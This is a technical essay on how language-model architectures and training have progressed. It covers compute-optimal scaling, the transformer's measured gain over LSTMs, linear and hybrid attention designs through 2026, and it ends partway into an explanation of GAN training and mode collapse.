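Training takes about six FLOPs per weight for each token, so training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes $C \approx 6ND$ FLOPs. The same compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about five times larger and only doubling the training text.

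*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) corrected this rule with more than 400 training runs, which indicated that model size and data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2 times. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, using the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla used four times as much data and did better on a wide range of tasks. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), other groups have since replicated the finding that size and data should grow at roughly the same rate.

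Gundlach and his co-authors calculated the value of the correction from a formula that the Chinchilla team had fitted:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion weights trained on 43 billion tokens, for which the formula predicts a loss of 2.22. The data term accounts for 0.43 of the 0.53 nats above the minimum, so the model has too little training text. The formula predicts the same loss for a model of 3.2 billion weights trained on 180 billion tokens. Training that model takes 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so the rebalancing cuts the compute by a factor of 3.7. This factor grows with scale, from about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOPs to about 7 at 10²³.

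The 2023 total also includes a gain of 1.3 from the newer components and a gain of 2 from mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many feed-forward networks but run only a few of them for each token. Neither gain grows with compute in this reconstruction. Gundlach and his co-authors took the gain of 2 from other papers and did not test it themselves.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share on a logarithmic scale |
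|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer trained by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Newer components and mixture-of-experts layers | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The 72% is a share of the 3,360 that the researchers could reconstruct. Measured against the 22,000, the switch from the LSTM would account for 59%. The split between the first two rows also depends on whether the architecture gets credit for the gain from rebalancing, which corrected how people trained transformers without changing the architecture. If builders had balanced size and data well from the start, the early transformer would have had a gain of about 1,300 over the LSTM, and the architecture would account for 88%.

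A single invention can look like steady progress if its advantage grows with compute. Laboratories have increased their compute about fourfold each year, and each increase widens the transformer's lead over the LSTM even if nobody changes the transformer. Gundlach and his co-authors illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM but stays at twice that of a transformer without experts.

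### How far the curves can be trusted

The largest LSTM runs in these experiments used around 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and the figure of 352 applies to a budget about 100,000 times larger. The experiments are therefore not conclusive proof that most progress in methods has favoured large scales, though *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats them as such. Anson Ho, the first author of the estimate of 22,000, raised this objection to an earlier version of the paper in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, and added that he didn't want to rely too heavily on one study.

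The earlier version, from November 2025, also had different totals. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, still quotes that version's gain of 21,400 for 2017 to 2025. Such changes are to be expected because the total depends heavily on the exponents. Gundlach and his co-authors tested this by making the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, where they had measurements. The total for 2023 then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The switch to the transformer and the rebalancing made up most of the total in every case, but the estimated gain could be ten times too high or seven times too low.

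The LSTMs were also very plain, with a single layer that grew only in width. In the largest one, the table of token vectors (50,257 tokens with 384 numbers each) held 19.3 million of the 20.5 million weights, which left about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The transformers also grew in depth, with one layer for every 16 numbers in a token's vector, so the largest had 16 layers. Gundlach and his co-authors used single-layer LSTMs because those with two layers did worse at every size they tried and had a lower exponent. But the LSTMs of Droppo and Elibol had several layers with residual connections and normalization, and in their experiments the gap was smaller. For every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, the exponents imply that its gain grew by a factor of about 1.5 in their experiments on speech and 2.4 in Gundlach's on text. Speech is a different kind of data, so this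 comparison proves little, but it is what one would expect if part of the gap came from the LSTMs' plain design rather than from recurrence.

The training texts were only 128 tokens long, which probably reduced the transformer's measured advantage by giving it few chances to use its access to distant words. Kaplan and colleagues had found the LSTM's weakness in the later part of a much longer context. But the LSTM's gradient calculation went back only 32 tokens, which may have kept it from learning to use even those 128. Most of the LSTM's settings, apart from the learning rate and dropout, came from a recipe for much smaller datasets. Gundlach and his co-authors found hardly any literature on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that a thorough search for better settings might narrow the gap, as years of such work have improved transformers.

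A direct check at large scale supports the same conclusion. Danieli and colleagues trained simplified LSTMs with 7 billion weights, and these performed comparably to transformers of similar size, though their design was no longer that of the 2017 LSTM. They would have been far behind if they had followed the plain LSTM's curve. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) also reports competitive performance for a modern recurrent relative of the LSTM.

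On balance, the transformer did save training compute compared with the recurrent networks used in 2017. Its advantage grew with compute on both speech and text, and FLOP counts understate that advantage because they leave out the LSTM's slow sequential training. The figure of 352 is best read as a sign that the gain at current scales is probably in the hundreds or thousands, if the curves continue. However, none of these experiments isolates self-attention. The transformer also differed from the LSTM in its feed-forward layers, residual connections and depth, any of which could have contributed to the better exponent.

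### Better data since 2019

The switch to transformers came before GPT-2, so improvements since GPT-2 need further explanations. The largest is compute. Ho and his co-authors attribute 60% to 95% of the performance gains to larger models and datasets, and the remaining 5% to 40% to better methods. But their estimate for better methods includes the effect of better training text, because their formula can't distinguish between a method that learns more from each token and a dataset with more useful tokens.

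An experiment published in September 2026, which Gundlach and his co-authors cite, separated the effect of newer datasets from that of newer ways of building and training models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model, and the collections from pages linked on Reddit to a web dataset filtered by a trained classifier. The researchers trained models using combinations of recipe and collection, with budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Losses on different training texts aren't comparable, so they measured performance by the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

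At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7. (The Chinchilla rebalancing also gave a gain of 3.7, but this is a coincidence.) The data and recipe gains were largely independent. Across all combinations of data and recipe at one compute budget, the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores.

This result is compatible with a large gain from the transformer, because the baseline, GPT-2, was already a transformer and the experiment did not test the move away from the LSTM. The experiment measures the value of later changes to the recipe, and it broadly agrees with Gundlach and his co-authors, who credit the changes other than rebalancing with a gain of 2.6. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a single case. Nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning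 and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train instead of $43,000. The post suggests that this factor of about 600 might consist of 6 for cheaper hardware, 8 for better data, 5 for better learning methods and 2.5 for more efficient programs. These are guesses by someone who admits to being an outsider to the field, but in them too, data matters more than model design.

The advantage of better data may be smaller in large models. A small model can store little, so the quality of its training text matters a great deal, while a large one has room for mediocre text as well. Strict filtering also shrinks the dataset, so a large model may have to train on the same text many times. According to a paper cited by Forethought, filtering stops being worthwhile once there is enough compute. Gundlach et al. cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs in which most older web datasets were within a factor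 of three of one another, although the researchers who made the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset.

The figure of 3.7 for recipes also leaves out what may be their main contribution. The paper reporting the September experiment argues that changes to models since 2019 mattered more for making large amounts of compute usable than for saving it. As models, texts and groups of chips grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out, and training becomes too slow to finish. Better placement of normalization, mixture-of-experts layers and programs such as FlashAttention reduce these problems. Training runs of 10¹⁹ FLOPs are too small to run into most of them, so the experiment could not measure the benefit of solving them.

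The same argument applies to the transformer itself. The gain of 352 is relative to an LSTM trained on 10²² FLOPs or more, which nobody in 2017 could have trained in a reasonable time. Ho and his co-authors similarly noted that their estimate of 7.2 could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute. In that case, some of the progress their analysis attributes to compute would depend on the architecture.

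### Reinforcement learning

Much of the progress since 2024 comes from training done after next-token prediction. In the most important form of reinforcement learning, a model writes out its reasoning and answers to many problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks. Training then raises the probability of the attempts that led to correct answers. This changes the training objective and can leave the architecture unchanged.

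Forethought thinks this technique probably produced the greatest single leap in AI performance in recent years. The Epoch AI newsletter lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests such as GPQA and MATH as they would have from about ten times the training compute. Gundlach and his co-authors mention the same estimate and add that these models cost substantially more to run because they write much more text for each answer.

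No reliable figure exists for reinforcement learning's share of recent progress. Companies publish little about how much compute they spend on it, and the transformer's gain was measured by next-token loss, which does not capture the ability to solve a long problem. A single table of shares therefore can't combine a factor of ten on two tests with the 352.

Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale. A model has to solve some problems before training can reward its successes, and Forethought cites several papers in which small models improved less and stopped improving sooner than large ones. If reinforcement learning does depend on scale, some of its gains required the large models that transformers made practical to train, though Forethought found no experiment that measures how large that share is.

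## Whether softmax attention is necessary

The LSTM fell behind the transformer, but that is weak evidence that every other design would have fallen behind too. The strongest rivals today are variants of attention that drop the softmax, which turns an attention layer into a recurrent network. They are the main test of the premise that no alternative would have done as well.

### Attention as a recurrent network

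Softmax attention computes the output for token $t$ from its query and the keys and values of all the tokens so far:

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)\,v_j}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

The exponential ties each query to each key, so the layer has to go back through all the keys for every new query. Suppose the layer uses the plain dot product as the weight instead and skips the division. The sum then has a simpler form:

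$$o_t=\sum_{j\le t} v_j\,(k_j\cdot q_t)=\Big(\sum_{j\le t} v_j k_j^\top\Big)\, q_t = S_t\, q_t$$

The vectors here are columns, so $v_j k_j^\top$ is a matrix that contains every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the key. The query is now outside the sum. The layer can therefore add up these matrices as it reads, and discard the keys and values:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

This is linear attention, a recurrent network with a matrix as its state. In the "Rivers have banks" example, the state after three tokens is

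$$S_3=\begin{pmatrix}20&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&20\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}10&10\\10&10\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}30&10\\10&30\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the matrix by the query (2, 0) gives (60, 20). Weighting the three values by the query-key dot products of 4, 0 and 2 and adding them gives the same result. Dividing by the total weight of 6 gives (10, 3.33), which is close to the softmax output of (9.55, 2.32).

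When keys and values each have 128 numbers, a common size, the state of one head has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. A softmax head adds 256 numbers to its cache for each token, so the cache is larger than the state after 64 tokens and about 1,600 times as large at 100,000 tokens.

Softmax does, however, make it easier for a layer to pick out one token among many. If training makes the query for "banks" three times as long, the softmax weight on "Rivers" rises from 77% to 99%, because the exponential turns differences between scores into ratios. The linear weights stay at 67% for "Rivers" and 33% for "banks", because tripling every score leaves the proportions unchanged.

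In *Beyond Standard LLMs*, Sebastian Raschka describes one of the first versions of linear attention, from 2020, which replaced softmax's exponential with a simple function applied to the queries and keys. He remembers many such designs, but they lowered accuracy, and he never saw one in a leading open model. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) add that linear attention used to do worse than softmax attention even on short texts, where its small memory should matter least. They credit gates, which let old information fade, and the delta rule with narrowing the gap.

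### The gated delta rule

Plain linear attention only adds to its state. Suppose a door in a story is open at first and closed later. The layer stores the door's condition under the key (1, 0), as 10 for open and 4 for closed. After the layer has added both values, the query (1, 0) returns 14, which represents neither open nor closed.

A layer with the delta rule first looks up what the state already holds under the new key, and then writes only the difference:

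$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

In the example, the layer reads 10, computes a difference of 4 − 10 = −6 and adds it, so the query now returns 4. The number $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. At 0.5, the query would return 7. The correction does not change any value stored under (0, 1), a key at right angles to the first.

Gated DeltaNet, the version in recent models from Alibaba's Qwen team, also multiplies the old state by a number between 0 and 1 at every token. Each head has one such number, so everything in its state fades at the same rate. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which the Chinese company Moonshot AI developed for its Kimi models, has a separate number for each entry of the key. Some parts of the state can then fade within a few tokens while others last. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) gives the full update for KDA, which amounts to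 fading the old state first and then applying the delta rule to what is left:

$$F_t = S_{t-1}\,\text{Diag}(\alpha_t), \qquad S_t = F_t + \beta_t\,(v_t - F_t k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

Here $\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)$ is a matrix with the fading rates on its diagonal, and $F_t$ is the faded state. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion weights lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points.

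All these updates are linear in the old state, so networks that use them can train in parallel. The matrix that multiplies the old state differs from a diagonal matrix only by the outer product of two vectors, which keeps the computation needed to combine steps reasonable.

### Where attention ends

It isn't obvious whether such layers are still attention. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, treat them all as linear recurrent networks, which differ mainly in the matrix that multiplies the old state. In the table, $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged:

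| Layer | Matrix that multiplies the old state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | $I$ | Everything stays |
| Mamba-2 and mLSTM | $\alpha_t I$ | Everything in a head fades at one rate |
| DeltaNet | $I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top$ | The layer erases what it stored under the new key |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha_t(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$ | Erasing, plus one fading rate per head |
| KDA | $(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)$ | Erasing, plus a fading rate for each entry of the key |

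These layers have different origins. Mamba grew out of state-space models (SSMs), which engineers use to describe systems that change over time. The mLSTM is the main layer of xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM. It keeps the LSTM's input, forget and output gates but adds queries, keys and values, and its gates no longer depend on the previous output. Yet the mathematics is so similar that the paper introducing Mamba-2 is titled "Transformers are SSMs".

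Following the updates back through the text shows what they share with attention. In Mamba-2, leaving aside a factor for how strongly each token enters the state, the output is a sum of earlier values in which token $j$ has the weight

$$w_{tj} = (\alpha_{j+1}\cdots\alpha_t)\,(q_t\cdot k_j)$$

If every $\alpha$ is 0.9, a token 20 places back keeps 12% of its original weight. As in softmax attention, the weights depend on the content of the text, but they can be negative and don't have to sum to one.

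xLSTM, Mamba and KDA all count as attention if the term means any weighted sum whose weights come from the content. The original LSTM doesn't, because its nonlinear update can't be expanded into such a sum. None of the four counts if attention means comparing the current token with a separate record of every earlier token. Raschka's classification shows how arbitrary the boundary is. He regards Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear as transformers with state-space components, and similar hybrids from Nvidia and IBM as state-space models with transformer components, but concedes that they could all go into one category.

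On the broad definition, the premise is fairly safe. Models whose mixing weights stay the same for every text, such as Hyena, are bad at recall, and no successful large language model has worked that way. The narrow definition is a more informative test. Softmax attention keeps a separate record of every token, so it needs a lot of computation and memory on long texts but avoids the memory limit of a fixed-size state.

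### Models with no softmax attention

*xLSTM Scaling Laws*, published by Maximilian Beck and four colleagues in October 2025, compared 380 training runs of xLSTM with 292 of a transformer modelled on Meta's Llama 2. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion weights and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens, usually in texts of 8,192 tokens. xLSTM had the lower loss at equal training compute, over a compute range of almost five orders of magnitude.

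xLSTM's advantage came from using less compute to mix information between tokens. At each compute budget, the best xLSTM had more weights than the best transformer and trained on about as many tokens. Beck and his co-authors found that, among these best models, xLSTMs and transformers of the same size had about the same loss, so xLSTM did better because the same compute could train a larger model. The benefit grew with the length of the training texts, because attention takes up a growing share of a transformer's compute as texts get longer. xLSTM was also faster at generating text. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, it took 30% to 50% less time to produce its first token than a transformer of the same size, and even the largest xLSTM produced each later token faster than the smallest transformer.

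There are several reasons for caution. Sepp Hochreiter, co-inventor of the LSTM, is one of the study's five authors, and the work came from his university group in Linz and from NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. The study's transformers used a 2023 design with full attention in every layer, whereas many current transformers limit most layers to nearby tokens, which would save some of the compute. The transformers' loss also fell slightly faster with compute. At 22 tokens per weight, near the best ratio for a transformer, the exponents were 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM, so ten times the compute lowered the transformer's loss by 10.9% and xLSTM's by 10.3%. If that difference is real, xLSTM's lead shrinks with scale. Siems and colleagues cite the study as showing that transformers overtake xLSTM when models train on very large amounts of text for their size, although the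 study's October 2025 version describes xLSTM as better throughout.

More importantly, the study measured only loss and speed, leaving tests of other tasks and long texts to future work. A serious weakness in recall may hardly affect the average loss.

Experiments with KDA have the same strength and expose the weakness. Siems and colleagues trained models of 47 million to 1.7 billion weights and found that those with KDA in every layer had a lower loss than transformers with the same number of weights. In a separate experiment, they trained models of 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, with and without softmax attention in every fourth layer:

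| Test | KDA in every layer | Softmax attention in every fourth layer |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 15.73 | 15.04 |
| Average of common-sense tests | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Recall from short passages (SQuAD) | 38.2% | 42.7% |
| Recall from web pages (SWDE) | 49.6% | 64.8% |
| Recall from long documents (FDA) | 30.4% | 64.8% |

The softmax layers made no difference on the common-sense tests but more than doubled the score on the hardest recall test. A developer who looked only at the first two rows could easily conclude that softmax attention was almost useless.

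Recall without softmax attention also depends heavily on the prompt. Lindqvist and Orvieto had models find items hidden in 2,000-token texts. In one of the harder tasks, an ordinary softmax model found 69% to 99% of the items, depending on the version of the test, while a model with KDA found 5% to 97%. With the right prompt, KDA's fixed-size state was nearly good enough, but users can't be expected to know which prompt that is.

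### One attention layer in four

Most developers who use linear attention keep some softmax layers. Qwen3-Next (2025) alternates three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, with one layer of full softmax attention. Kimi Linear uses the same ratio, with Kimi Delta Attention in place of Gated DeltaNet. Its full-attention layers use multi-head latent attention, a form of softmax attention that saves memory by compressing the keys and values.

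Zhang and colleagues used the same recipe to train Kimi Linear, a hybrid model with 48 billion weights, and a version with only full attention. The hybrid did better on all the tasks they tested. It also needed up to 75% less cache, because three quarters of its layers don't have a cache that grows with the text. With a context of one million tokens, it generated text up to six times as fast.

They also varied the ratio. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, gives the results as perplexity on held-out text:

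| Linear layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |

The differences are small. The gap between 5.77 and 5.65 is about 0.02 nats of loss. One linear layer per attention layer did about as well as three but doubles the number of layers with a growing cache, so three is the better choice.

*What Broke & Why* also reports that removing the linear layers from a trained hybrid raised perplexity more than 35,000-fold, while removing the attention layers raised it about 82-fold. It concludes that the linear layers are the backbone of the model and that attention merely refines their output. This conclusion is too strong, because even an 82-fold rise makes the model practically useless. The trained model also had three times as many linear layers as attention layers, and a model that has learned to rely on a layer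 can fail when that layer is removed, even if a different design could work without it.

More surprisingly, hybrids can do better than full attention even when saving compute is not a concern. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports a large controlled comparison in which a hybrid learned more efficiently than Olmo 3, an open transformer, and did better on later tests, including some with long texts. The paper also proves that a hybrid can represent some artificial tasks that neither a transformer nor a recurrent network can represent alone.

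Recurrent layers may add the ability to track changes, which attention does poorly. If $\beta_t$ can go up to 2 instead of 1, a delta-rule layer can reverse the sign of a stored number instead of erasing it. A layer that stores 1 and reverses its sign at each 1 in the input ends with −1 if the number of 1s is odd and 1 if it is even, which solves the parity task. Siems and colleagues also allowed negative fading rates. With both changes, a single KDA layer trained on sequences of up to 32 steps could follow three hidden objects through longer series of rearrangements, while the standard version failed. But this made almost no difference in their language models of 1.3 billion weights, so it is unclear how much the ability helps with ordinary text.

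Moonshot AI has since used the hybrid design at a much larger scale in Kimi K3, released in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and is essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports, from K3's published configuration, that 69 of the model's 93 layers use KDA and 24 use full attention. Every fourth layer is an attention layer, and there is one more at the end. Attention layers make up 25.8% of the total, and the median among seven hybrids from 2026 was also about a quarter.

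### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax first trained a model of about 15 billion weights with linear attention alone, according to Li Na (2026) in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. The model performed nearly as well as a transformer. In larger models, however, the developers found problems with retrieving exact details from long texts, and they put some softmax attention back.

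MiniMax-01, a model with 456 billion weights released in January 2025, has one softmax attention layer after every seven layers of Lightning Attention, an older form of linear attention without the delta rule. Its developers did about 3,700 trial training runs before committing to this design.

At larger scale, the hybrid also did worse than full attention on multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to connect several facts or intermediate conclusions. Raschka similarly reports that it handled ordinary prompts well but had poor accuracy in reasoning and multi-turn conversations. The tests MiniMax used for its earlier model had not revealed the problem. The company released one more model with Lightning Attention, MiniMax-M1, in June 2025, but returned to full attention in every layer for MiniMax-M2 later that year.

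According to Li, the developers found a partial remedy. With new tests and a different training method, hybrids caught up with full attention in small experiments. They worried that they might not discover other weaknesses until they had trained a very large model. Full attention required more computation, but they knew how it would behave.

This is good evidence that a model with low loss and good scores on standard tests can still have a real defect. It is weaker evidence against hybrids in general, because MiniMax used an older form of linear attention and half Kimi Linear's share of softmax layers. The success of Kimi K3 also suggests that mixing linear and softmax attention doesn't necessarily cause the problem.

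MiniMax soon moved away from full attention. AI agents, which work through many steps with tools, accumulate web pages, code and error messages that they may need again later, and full attention over such a long record takes a lot of compute. In June 2026 the company released M3 with sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. By MiniMax's own figures, M3 needs about a twentieth of the previous generation's compute per token with a context of one million tokens.

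### Sparse attention and the newest open models

Sparse attention keeps the softmax but applies it to fewer tokens. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which several companies have adopted, a small scoring network that needs little compute first ranks the earlier tokens. The attention layer then computes its weighted average over only the highest-ranked ones, often 2,048 of them, or about 0.2% of a million-token text. Unlike a linear attention layer, a sparse layer keeps a separate record of every token, so it can use any of them later. However, the scoring network may leave out a token that matters.

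DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, reduces the record itself. Most of its layers use either compressed sparse attention, which combines compression with a selection of this kind, or a heavily compressed form of attention. Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of published designs, lists the layers of these and other open models, and the amount of cache they need for each token. Some of the larger models of 2026 are:

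| Model | Month in 2026 | Linear or recurrent layers | Softmax attention layers | Cache per token, in kilobytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | February | 0 | 62 full | 248 |
| Qwen3.5 | February | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 full | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 | April | 0 | 61 compressed | 9.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | June | 48 Mamba-2 | 12 full | 12 |
| MiniMax M3 | June | 0 | 57 sparse, 3 full | 120 |
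| Kimi K3 | July | 69 KDA | 24 full | 27 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October | 0 | 72 sparse | 81 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | 69 KDA | 24 sparse | 33 |

The cache sizes also depend on how much each attention layer compresses its keys and values, so they don't measure the effect of linear attention alone. DeepSeek V4, for example, has the smallest cache in the table but no linear attention layers.

The proportion of layers with attention also varies between models, although the median is one quarter. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, attention is used in one in five of the layers that mix information between tokens. A KDA hybrid that extends Ling 3.0 Flash, released in October, uses it in only one layer in eight.

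Developers have started to combine both ways of saving compute. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses the attention layers of Kimi K3, converted from full to sparse attention. Li gives two earlier examples from August: Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each sparse one, and GLM-5.3-Flash, with 34 KDA layers and 11 sparse ones. No layer in these three models computes a softmax over the whole text. The conversion in K3.1 Pro saves computation but not memory, since the cache grew from 27 to 33 kilobytes per token.

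A snapshot of Raschka's gallery taken on 26 November 2026 lists 11 models from that month. Three have linear or recurrent layers. The other eight use only softmax attention, but in seven of them, most or all layers attend only to nearby tokens, a selection of tokens or a compressed record. The eighth is a research model with full attention in all 48 layers. Every 2026 model in the gallery has some form of softmax attention. The gallery is one person's selection, but it includes most of the well-known open models.

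OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the layer layouts of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether these models use full, sparse or linear attention, or in what proportions. In 2025, Raschka counted GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 as transformers, which is probably right in the broad sense of the term.

### The need for attention in 2017 and today

Between 2017 and 2020, developers had none of these alternatives in a usable form. Linear attention appeared in 2020 and was clearly worse than softmax attention. Researchers applied the delta rule to it in 2021, and Mamba followed in 2023, xLSTM in 2024, and KDA in 2025. When GPT-2, a transformer, came out in 2019, the other available designs were the LSTM, which fell further behind as compute grew; convolutional networks with fixed weights; and simple linear recurrences that could train in parallel but could not look up a value by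 its key.

On this evidence, softmax attention was the best available choice for large language models in those years. It is harder to show that nothing else could have worked, because nobody spent comparable effort on scaling convolutions or linear recurrences. Without the transformer, researchers might also have developed matrix-state networks sooner. But the modern alternatives draw heavily on the transformer. Linear attention began as an approximation of softmax attention, and xLSTM and KDA both use queries, keys and values in blocks that also include the transformer's feed-forward layers and residual connections.

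Models built today do not need full softmax attention in every layer. Hybrids with full attention in a quarter of their layers match or beat transformers in controlled comparisons, and at least one of the largest open models has that design. It is much less clear whether a model can do without softmax attention entirely. Linear models do well on loss, but even the newest ones lose a lot of accuracy in recall, and adding a few attention layers restores most of it with modest overhead.

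Developers therefore have little reason to risk removing the last of these layers, and keeping them doesn't prove that a very large model would fail without them. The largest xLSTM in the scaling study had 7 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 400 times as many. MiniMax's model with only linear attention looked fine at 15 billion weights, and its problems with retrieval became clear only in larger models.

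## How adversarial training works and why it is unstable

The comparisons between softmax attention and its alternatives all kept next-token prediction as the objective. Adversarial training replaces that objective with an error signal from a second network.

### The game between generator and discriminator

Let $G(z)$ be the sample that the generator makes from a vector of random numbers $z$, and $D(x)$ the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample $x$ is real. Goodfellow and colleagues defined training as a game over a single quantity $V$:

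$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first term averages over real samples and the second over generated ones. If the discriminator gives a real image 0.9 and a generated one 0.2, the two terms sum to ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 = −0.33. If it gives both images 0.5, the sum is −1.39. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it.

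Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. The software draws a batch of real examples and a batch of random vectors, then shifts the discriminator's weights slightly in the direction that raises $V$. It then draws new random vectors and shifts the generator's weights in the direction that lowers $V$. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for several discriminator steps per generator step, but used one in their experiments because that required the least computation.

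The generator never receives a real example. It learns only through the discriminator, whose gradient indicates which small changes to a sample would make it look more real. This is one obstacle to using GANs for text, because words, unlike pixels, can't change by small amounts.

### The best discriminator and the Jensen-Shannon divergence

Suppose the discriminator is always the best possible one for the current generator. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a sample in the real data and $q(x)$ the probability that the generator produces it. The sample then contributes $p\log D + q\log(1-D)$ to $V$. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to $D$ is zero, so $p/D = q/(1-D)$, which gives

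$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

If a sample is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output, the best discriminator outputs 0.75. If the generator matches the data perfectly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every sample.

Let $m = (p+q)/2$ be the average of the two distributions. Then $D^* = p/2m$ and $1 - D^* = q/2m$. Putting these into $V$ takes a $\log 2$ out of each term and leaves

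$$V(D^*,G) = -\log 4 + \text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \text{KL}(q\,\|\,m) = -\log 4 + 2\,\text{JSD}(p,q)$$

Here $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(p/m)$ over samples from $p$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is half the sum of the two KL terms. It is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical, and is at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. A generator trained against a perfect discriminator therefore minimizes the JSD between real and generated data, and the best generator matches the data distribution exactly.

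Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this point if the discriminator is optimal at every step and each step adjusts the generator's probabilities directly. In practice, training adjusts a network's weights instead, so the proof doesn't apply.

### An example with two images

Suppose the real data consist of just two images, a cat and a dog, which are equally common. Maximum likelihood would minimize $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is the average surprise minus the lowest value any model could reach. The table compares that penalty with the Jensen-Shannon divergence for four generators:

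| Generator's share of cats and dogs | Best discriminator's output for cat and dog | Likelihood penalty, in nats | Jensen-Shannon divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.36 and 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.34 and 0.98 | 1.61 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.33 and 1 | infinite | 0.22 |

The likelihood penalty grows without limit as dogs disappear from the output, because the surprisal of each real dog grows without limit. The Jensen-Shannon divergence barely changes between the last two rows. It is only 0.22 nats, less than a third of its maximum, for a generator that no longer produces half the data.

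Likelihood has the opposite weakness. In *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022) give the example of a model that treats every human age from 0 to some maximum as equally likely. Maximum likelihood sets the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest person alive, because any lower value would give that person a probability of zero. About 17% of the model's samples are then people aged 100 or over, which is far too many. A lower maximum would produce samples that are harder to tell from real ages, but it would leave out the very old. Alvarez-Melis et al. stress that this conflict arises because the model is so crude. A model flexible enough to match the data can achieve a high likelihood and also produce realistic samples.

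### Mode collapse

Mode collapse is the failure in which a generator produces only part of the variety in the data. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, writes that total collapse to a single output is rare but partial collapse is common, for example when many of the generated images are different views of the same dog. It can be severe. In a standard test, each image combines three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. The early convolutional network DCGAN produced only 99 of them, according to a table in Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*

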